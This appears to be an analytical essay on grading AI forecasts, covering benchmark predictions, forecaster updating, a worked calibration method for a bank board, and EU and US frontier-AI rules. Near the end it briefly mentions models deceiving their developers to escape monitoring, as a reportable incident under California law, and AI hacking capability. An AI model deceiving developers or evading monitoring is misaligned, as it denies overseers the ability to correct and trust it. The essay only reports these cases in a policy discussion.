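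Well-known predictions about the workplace did worse. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of the 11 public predictions it tracks and counted only the Olympiad gold medal prediction as correct. The four misses were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code by 2025, and be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site picks the most prominent predictions, so the list doesn't represent AI experts in general. But three of the four misses are about how quickly AI would take over jobs, and several of these predictions came from people who run AI companies.

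The annual State of AI Report has a longer record, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 predictions since 2018. The predictions came without probabilities, so nobody can tell whether a 48% hit rate is good. It would be impressive if the forecasters had thought each event 30% likely, but poor if they had thought each one nearly certain.

### How the rule decides the grade

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions that the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released in January 2025. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the paper that introduced it, called it "plausible that models could exceed 50% accuracy" by the end of that year. This prediction looks easy to grade because it has a number and a deadline.

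The sentence doesn't specify whether models may use tools such as web search, whether every question counts (about one in ten needs an image), or whose measurement decides. These choices make a large difference. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini model scored 13% on the text questions, while OpenAI's Deep Research, which browses the web, scored 26.6%, according to Manifold's *Before what year will AI achieve 95% or higher score*. Most leaderboards, including Scale AI's official one, exclude tool use, according to Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*. Many people also confuse scores on the full exam with scores on the text questions.

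In July 2025 xAI reported results for Grok 4 Heavy with tools on both versions of the exam. The official figure comes from Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026), a forecasting question that relies on the CAIS dashboard.

| Rule | Score | Above 50% by the end of 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Text questions only, tools allowed, company's own figure | 50.7% (Grok 4 Heavy, July 2025) | Yes |
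| Full exam, tools allowed, company's own figure | 44.4% (Grok 4 Heavy, July 2025) | Not by July |
| CAIS dashboard | 38.3% (Gemini 3 Pro, February 2026) | No |

Unlike the word "plausible", a probability can be scored. At one point in 2025, traders on Manifold's *What will be the best AI performance on Humanity's Last Exam*, a prediction market that used the official leaderboard and the full exam, put the chance of a score above 50% at 57%. Official scores stayed lower, so that forecast's Brier score is 0.57², or 0.32. Under the first rule in the table, it would have been 0.43², or 0.18. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25, so the same forecast is worse than that under one rule and better under the other. Traders would presumably have bet more on a high score under the looser rule, which is a reason to settle the rule before anyone forecasts. Forecasters on Metaculus were further off,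 with an early median forecast of 64.6% for the full exam on Metaculus' *What will be the best score by an AI* (2025).

With a few more words, the paper's sentence could have been a testable forecast, such as "a 40% chance that a model will score above 50% on all questions, without tools, on the official leaderboard on December 31, 2025". As written, it is compatible with almost any outcome, because something plausible may still not happen.

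### Whether forecasters changed after seeing their grades

The best repeated measurement comes from the expert panel. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, panelists estimated how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. The institute compared answers from the same people, which matters because an average can also change when different people answer, as *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) notes.

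Superforecasters moved most, from 7.50 to 7.89, while experts rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the public from 7.18 to 7.25. Superforecasters had been further off than experts about AI in the 2022 tournament, so their larger correction is encouraging. But the shift was modest. About 74% of people stayed within one point of their earlier answer, while 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more than a point.

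This comparison can't separate the effect of scores from the effect of news, because all the panelists lived through the same nine months of new models and no control group went without scores. The institute could test this cheaply by sending a random half of the panel their own scored forecasts before it next repeats the survey. Any learning also seems to have been incomplete, since on the METR question a model came close to the experts' year-end forecast before the survey closed.

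Todd says he learned from two forecasting errors. In early 2025 he assumed that the faster progress since 2024 might fade, so he often forecast a point midway between the old trend and the new one. He also failed to see that on a steady exponential curve, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. He corrected both errors by the end of 2025 and reports better forecasts since. His account names specific mistakes and remedies, which is more than most reviews produce, but he is judging his own forecasts and has no benchmark to compare them with.

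The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, comes closest to a structured feedback review, because it wrote down a detailed forecast, waited, measured the pace and adjusted. Its timelines grew longer during 2025, but in April 2026 its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an automated coder when it would sooner lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

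In August, Kokotajlo moved his forecast one month sooner because of the new grade of about 75%. Lifland had earlier added time to an older model's prediction to allow for unknown problems. He, by contrast, thought the record so far supported that delay, and he planned to add time again, though less than before.

Three months later, all of them expected AI to replace a company's human researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the main cause was a METR estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, largely because of AI. From this they calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

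One new measurement therefore moved their forecasts far more than a year of grading had. This may be reasonable, since the grades covered 2025 and the first half of 2026, while the measurement covered conditions in the autumn. If METR's estimate holds up, though, Lifland was wrong to conclude from the record that forecasts should allow more time. METR thought that anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate was possible. The forecasters published their update in a hurry and warned that it might contain modeling errors, so their next review will be a good test of whether they overreacted.

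### Why benchmark questions settle first

Forecasts of benchmark scores are easy to grade. Each benchmark has questions and a scoring rule written in advance, a computer can usually mark the answers, and companies want to publicize how each new model performs. Graders also don't need to agree on what caused a score. Forecasts about harm, jobs or loss of control have none of these advantages.

AI's effect on programmers' speed is harder to measure than benchmark performance, and a forecast that AI would double their speed would be too high by one measure and too low by another. METR's first randomized trial found that developers took longer when they could use early-2025 AI tools. A later METR study found that they worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI, though METR thought its method understated the gain because developers who found AI useful were less likely to take part. In an April 2026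 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speedup at about four times.

When no measurement exists, question writers often rely on opinion to decide the outcome. The panel's median expert expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050 if it arrives this century. That forecast is judged by whether more than half of the panelists agree that AGI exists. One question in the 2022 tournament depends on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%. OpenAI's danger ratings have a related weakness because the company sets its own ratings and can abolish them.

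Jobs data come out every month, but separating AI's effect from everything else takes years. Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have little effect on employment or economic output by now, and so far they appear to have been right. But a forecaster who always predicts no change would have done equally well, so the record doesn't show whether anyone could predict a break in the trend.

Forecasts of catastrophe are the hardest to check. Suppose one person gives a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe between 2022 and 2100, another gives 1%, and both spread the risk evenly over time. The first forecast then implies a 98.7% chance of ten years without a catastrophe, and the second implies 99.9%. Ten such years would favor the second person by a factor of only 1.01. By comparison, the Olympiad gold medal alone favored the tournament's experts over its superforecasters by a factor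 of almost four. Scores calculated after a catastrophe would come too late to be of much use.

The 2022 tournament gives no support for using short-range accuracy to judge long-range forecasts. Every correlation between participants' accuracy on the settled questions and their views of the long-term risks was close to zero. The next large batch of questions settles in 2030. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, similarly finds that the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about how AI would develop up to 2026 mostly came true, while the political and cultural ones mostly did not. Nardo thinks politics and the economy will increasingly determine what happens with AI, so a good record of forecasting benchmarks will become a weaker guide to future accuracy.

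AI systems may soon make it cheap to forecast ordinary questions. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialized systems now equal or beat the best humans on these questions. Alexander also lists conditional forecasts among the remaining problems, since nobody can check them unless the condition is met.

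## What boards and governments can take from this for AI

A bank's directors may need to know how soon AI could break into the bank's systems, and a ministry may need to know how soon AI will do the jobs the ministry trains people for. Both rely on advisers, and the record so far suggests that forecasters tend to underestimate AI's progress on tests and sometimes overestimate how fast it changes workplaces. A structured feedback review should help a board notice such errors. Nobody has tested the whole procedure below, but some evidence supports each step.

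### How to run the review

Suppose the bank's board holds a review every three months. Its advisers state each forecast as a probability, with a deadline and a rule for deciding the outcome. A forecast such as "AI will soon be good at hacking" has none of these. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that the best result on one simulated attack on a company network was six successes in ten attempts. A usable question at that point was whether any model would succeed in nine of ten attempts by the end of the year. The rule should fix how much text a model may process, because AISI found that models do better with a larger allowance. Small differences of this kind determined whether AI had passed 50% on Humanity's Last Exam in 2025.

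The board needs many questions that settle within months, because twenty forecasts would usually reveal overconfidence that five rarely would. Questions that all concern AI test scores provide less evidence because their outcomes are related, so the advisers should also forecast revenue, adoption, security incidents and new laws.

Next, the board needs a benchmark forecast for the same questions. A trend line is easy to produce, and individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat one. An outside panel is also useful where one exists. Without a benchmark, the board can't tell whether forecasts missed because the advisers were weak or because the year was surprising, as it was for the Bank of England when inflation surged.

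Someone other than the advisers, such as the bank's internal auditors, should judge how each question turned out and calculate the scores. Open Philanthropy's staff usually scored their own predictions, and American intelligence agencies graded estimates they had helped to write, so either record may reflect generous scoring.

The scorer then goes through each adviser's calibration feedback with them in person. This kind of coaching improved calibration in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's small experiments, but automated scores did not in Martin and Mandel's larger ones. It may take years for enough of an adviser's forecasts to resolve, so early reports will have to pool the team's results, which can hide individual errors.

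The board can also correct the forecasts, but the correction has to fit the error. The formula that suited underconfident Canadian intelligence analysts would be wrong for advisers who underestimate AI, because it would lower a 20% forecast to 4.5%. Multiplying the odds by a constant would work better for these advisers. The board should keep the uncorrected forecasts and drop the correction if it stops helping. Past bias was mostly a poor guide to correcting the Bank of England's later wage and unemployment forecasts.

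Finally, the board decides in advance what it will do at each probability. Otherwise it may ignore the forecasts, as U.S. intelligence agencies ignored their own prediction market in most of their reports. Suppose a security upgrade would cost the bank $2 million, and not having it when AI reaches a certain level would cost $8 million. Upgrading is worthwhile if the chance of AI reaching that level is above 25%, since 25% of $8 million is $2 million. The directors can agree on that 25% threshold before they see any forecast.

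### Twelve milestones at 20%

Suppose the advisers gave each of twelve AI milestones a 20% chance of happening within a year, and six happened. Their Brier score would be 0.34, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time. Because they gave every milestone the same probability, their forecasts had zero discrimination, meaning they didn't help the board tell which milestones were more likely to happen.

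If the events were independent and each really had a 20% chance, the probability of exactly six would be

C(12, 6) × 0.2⁶ × 0.8⁶ = 924 × 0.000064 × 0.262 ≈ 1.6%

Six or more would happen about 1.9% of the time if the milestones were independent. But one better AI model can reach several milestones at once, so this is weaker evidence against the advisers than it seems.

For example, suppose that one year in five is a fast year, in which each milestone has a 50% chance, and that in other years each has a 12.5% chance. Each milestone's overall chance is still 20% (0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 12.5%). Six or more milestones would happen in about 61% of fast years and 0.2% of other years, so perfectly calibrated advisers would look this bad in about 12% of all years.

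The board should therefore raise the next 20% forecasts, but not to 50%. One simple method is a weighted average:

revised forecast = (*m* × 20% + *n* × 50%) ÷ (*m* + *n*)

Here *n* is the number of independent results that the twelve milestones are worth, and *m* is the number that the board thinks the advisers' judgment is worth. If *r* is the correlation between any two milestones, then *n* = 12 ÷ (1 + 11*r*). In this example the variance of the milestones' chances between years is 0.0225. Dividing that by 0.2 × 0.8 gives *r* = 0.14, so *n* is about 4.7.

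If the board sets *m* at 10, the revised forecast is 30%, compared with 36% if the milestones had been independent. The choice of *m* is a judgment, but the forecast stays above 25% whether *m* is 5 (35%) or 20 (26%), so the bank should go ahead with the upgrade. A low *m* is easier to defend here because other forecasters have also underestimated AI test results.

The table shows how much each choice would worsen the expected Brier score, compared with knowing the true rate.

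| True rate next year | Keep 20% | Move to 30% | Move to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| 35% | 0.023 | 0.003 | 0.023 |
| 50% | 0.090 | 0.040 | 0 |

Moving to 30% is never very costly. Either of the other choices could cost 0.09.

Comparison with an outside panel can change this conclusion. If a panel had given the same milestones an average probability of 45%, it would have scored about 0.25, and the board should shift toward the panel's numbers. If the panel had also said 20%, a fast year becomes a more plausible explanation. The board should also check which milestones happened. If five of the six were test scores, it should raise the advisers' forecasts of test scores and mostly leave their workplace forecasts alone. It needs to choose such groups before the results come in, because it is easy to find a pattern afterward.

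Moving from 20% to 30% multiplies the odds by about 1.7. The same correction would raise a 10% forecast to 16%. The twelve results contain no direct evidence about 10% forecasts, so this assumes that the advisers make the same mistake at every probability.

### What the rules already require

The clearest duty to forecast AI is in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company that signs the code defines risk tiers by what its models can do. For each risk with tiers, it must estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier it has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions. METR (2025) included a section for these estimates in a sample framework that anyone may copy.

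The chapter's rules on frameworks, risk assessment and model reports don't require companies to compare their old estimates with what happened. The closest requirement is the safety margin companies must allow when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. It has to reflect uncertainty in the assessments, and the chapter lists "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as an example. Companies also review their frameworks at least once a year, but those reviews check whether the framework is adequate and whether the company followed it.

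The AI Office, which oversees the code for the Commission, could do the scoring itself. It gets unredacted access to each framework and every update within five business days, so it will have each company's successive estimates. Suppose a company puts the chance of passing a tier at 10% by the end of 2026, 30% by the end of 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028, and passes it in mid-2027. Its three forecasts would have Brier scores of 0.01, 0.49 and 0.16. A range such as "2027 to 2029" would be harder to score, because it doesn't include how sure the company was. Model reports must also describe how a company's models may change over the next six months, which would give the office some forecasts it could score sooner.

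The office may not have the staff for this. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter warned that nobody there was responsible for scanning the frontier of AI development, and they asked for a foresight unit. The companies have discussed combining their estimates into an industry view, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. A combined estimate would be a useful benchmark if each company recorded its own first. Their next meeting, on July 17, 2026, covered how models behave in use, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

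Three American states have laws covering the same companies, mainly those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The laws are the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which amended the state's RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

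| Rule | Forecasts of future AI | Regular reviews | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Timelines to the next risk tier | Framework yearly, reports on the most capable models usually every six months | Independent evaluators, AI Office |
| California SB 53 | None | Framework yearly, risk summaries every three months | Companies describe their use of third parties |
| New York RAISE Act | None | Framework yearly, risk summaries every three months | Companies describe their use of third parties |
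| Illinois SB 315 | None | Framework yearly, risk summaries every three months | Yearly independent audit |

The state laws' provisions on frameworks, risk summaries and audits don't require companies to forecast AI progress, so there is nothing to score. New York's governor signed the state's amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed on July 6, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies the audits as the main difference from the other two laws. Starting in 2028, auditors will check compliance. They can't have a financial interest in the company, and their pay can't depend on the result. Those would be good rules for forecast scorers too. Legislators could add forecasts to the audit with a short amendment.

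All three laws ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so company lawyers might worry that a written forecast would violate them if it proved wrong. But the ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. That should protect an honest forecast, especially one that gives its reasons.

### Organizations that looked back at AI forecasts

AISI has compared its earlier estimates with results. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. AISI estimated that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete 16-minute tasks with an 80% success rate. Starting from that level, a year of progress would bring the length to 45 minutes at the slower pace and 94 minutes at the faster one.

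Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then beat both trends by a wide margin. The February estimate had looked solid because it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. AISI published the old estimates alongside the new results and wrote that it didn't know whether the two models were an isolated break or part of a faster trend. This was unusually open for a public body, but it falls short of a full review. AISI warns that its curve is not a prediction, and the estimates can't be given a Brier score without probabilities. Mythos Preview also completed all six of the longest tasks every time, so AISI is building harder ones. Any board that uses such a test should check that it will still be able to measure progress a year later.

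OpenAI has looked back at a goal it set in public. In autumn 2025, The Information reported the company's prediction that AI would do intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, announced that the company had reached the first goal by its own measurements, a qualification Fortune (2026) also noted. The post defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but it doesn't give a success rate that would count as passing. In the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. A skeptic could count that against the claim, though the definition allows for human direction.

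OpenAI also controls much of the outcome, so meeting the date is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it would be for an outsider. The company could fix this for its 2028 goal by publishing now the tasks, the pass mark and the name of an outside judge. It already wants a law requiring AI companies to track publicly how much AI is speeding up AI development. Such a law would be more useful if it also required companies to publish forecasts of those measures.

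In early 2025, researchers extended the trend on the SWE-bench Verified software test and predicted that scores would rise from roughly 60% to 87% by early 2026. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, judged this outside forecast largely correct and concluded that recent models are in line with long-term trends. AISI's results on hacking suggest otherwise. The tests may explain part of the difference, because a score of 87% can rise by only 13 more points, however much a model improves. The forum also cites only one successful forecast, so it is unclear how many similar ones failed.

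### Objections to scoring AI forecasts

Advisers can improve their scores by proposing easy questions or by arguing over unclear outcomes. An outside scorer and a benchmark on the same questions prevent most of this. It is harder to stop AI companies from influencing the outcomes. A developer can train its model for a particular test, and OpenAI sets its own danger ratings. A board can protect itself by using several measures from different organizations. AISI calculates that METR's results on software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months, close to AISI's own figure of 4.7 months for hacking. A developer would find it difficult to distort both. Ranking advisers and rewarding only first place would give those who are behind a reason to gamble on extreme forecasts. Comparing each adviser with the benchmark avoids that.

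Some people fear that scoring makes forecasters timid. The Brier score discourages timidity, but an adviser may care more about her reputation than her score. People remember a wrong forecast made at 90%, and an adviser who says 20% about everything never looks badly wrong on any one question. Directors can help by discussing forecasts only in batches and by asking for each adviser's discrimination, which would reveal this habit. If the whole team is consistently too cautious, the mechanical correction will remove part of the error.

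Forecasts of catastrophes are a more serious problem, because scoring them can't establish soon enough to be useful whether the chance of an AI catastrophe this century was 1% or 10%. A board should treat such estimates as untested, even when they come from an adviser who is excellent at forecasting test scores.

A board can score forecasts of warning signs. Under California's law, critical safety incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. From January 2027, a state office must report every year on the incidents it has reviewed. Two advisers who disagree about the risk of catastrophe could each forecast how many of these deception incidents there will be. If their forecasts differ, the reports may provide evidence for one adviser's view, which is more than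 they have now. The evidence would be weak, since companies report their own incidents, the state may not separate incidents by type, and a catastrophe could come without warning signs.

Yearly reviews may also be too slow for AI. AISI's estimate of the doubling time nearly halved in three months, and a newer version of Mythos Preview did better than an earlier one without any new product launch. Quarterly reviews would match the schedule of the risk summaries that the state laws already require, and a surprising result should prompt an extra review. The EU code similarly has companies update their model reports when something undermines their reasons for thinking a model safe. Frequent reviews could lead the board to overreact to a few results, so it could let advisers change their forecasts at any time but revise its correction formula only once a year.

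### Preparing for several outcomes

A board could instead spend less on prediction and more on being ready for whatever happens. AISI advises organizations to invest in basic security now, even though its evidence can't show when AI will reach any particular threshold. Suppose the bank from the earlier example, instead of upgrading immediately or doing nothing, can pay $0.3 million for plans and contracts that would let it upgrade quickly once AI reaches the milestone.

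| Choice | Cost if AI doesn't reach the milestone | Cost if it does | Expected cost at 20% | Expected cost at 30% | Expected cost at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 8 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Upgrade now | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Get ready, upgrade at the milestone | 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Get ready, but the warning comes too late half the time | 0.3 | 5.3 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.8 |

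*Costs in millions of dollars.*

If the warning always comes in time, getting ready is the cheapest choice for any probability between 5% and 85%, so the directors don't need to settle whether 20%, 30% or 50% is right. If the warning comes too late half the time, upgrading now is cheaper at any probability above 34%, so the choice depends on the forecast again. In that case the advisers should spend their effort on forecasting how much warning the bank will get.

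On August 7, 2026, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. The computing power the company allocated to models of that class fell by 59% in the following week. OpenAI could move quickly partly because it had already spent weeks tightening the security of its research systems. An organization that takes two years to build secure systems can't wait for a test result, so it needs a forecast to know when to start. The EU code combines the two approaches. Companies must state in advance which protections each risk tier requires, and they can use their timeline estimates to decide when to start building them.

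Preparation also helps with catastrophes that nobody can forecast well. If a measure costs $1 million and would prevent a $500 million loss, it is worth buying whenever the chance of that loss is above 0.2%, so people who estimate 1% and people who estimate 10% can agree to buy it. Their disagreement still matters for a $20 million measure, which is worth buying at 10% but not at 1%.
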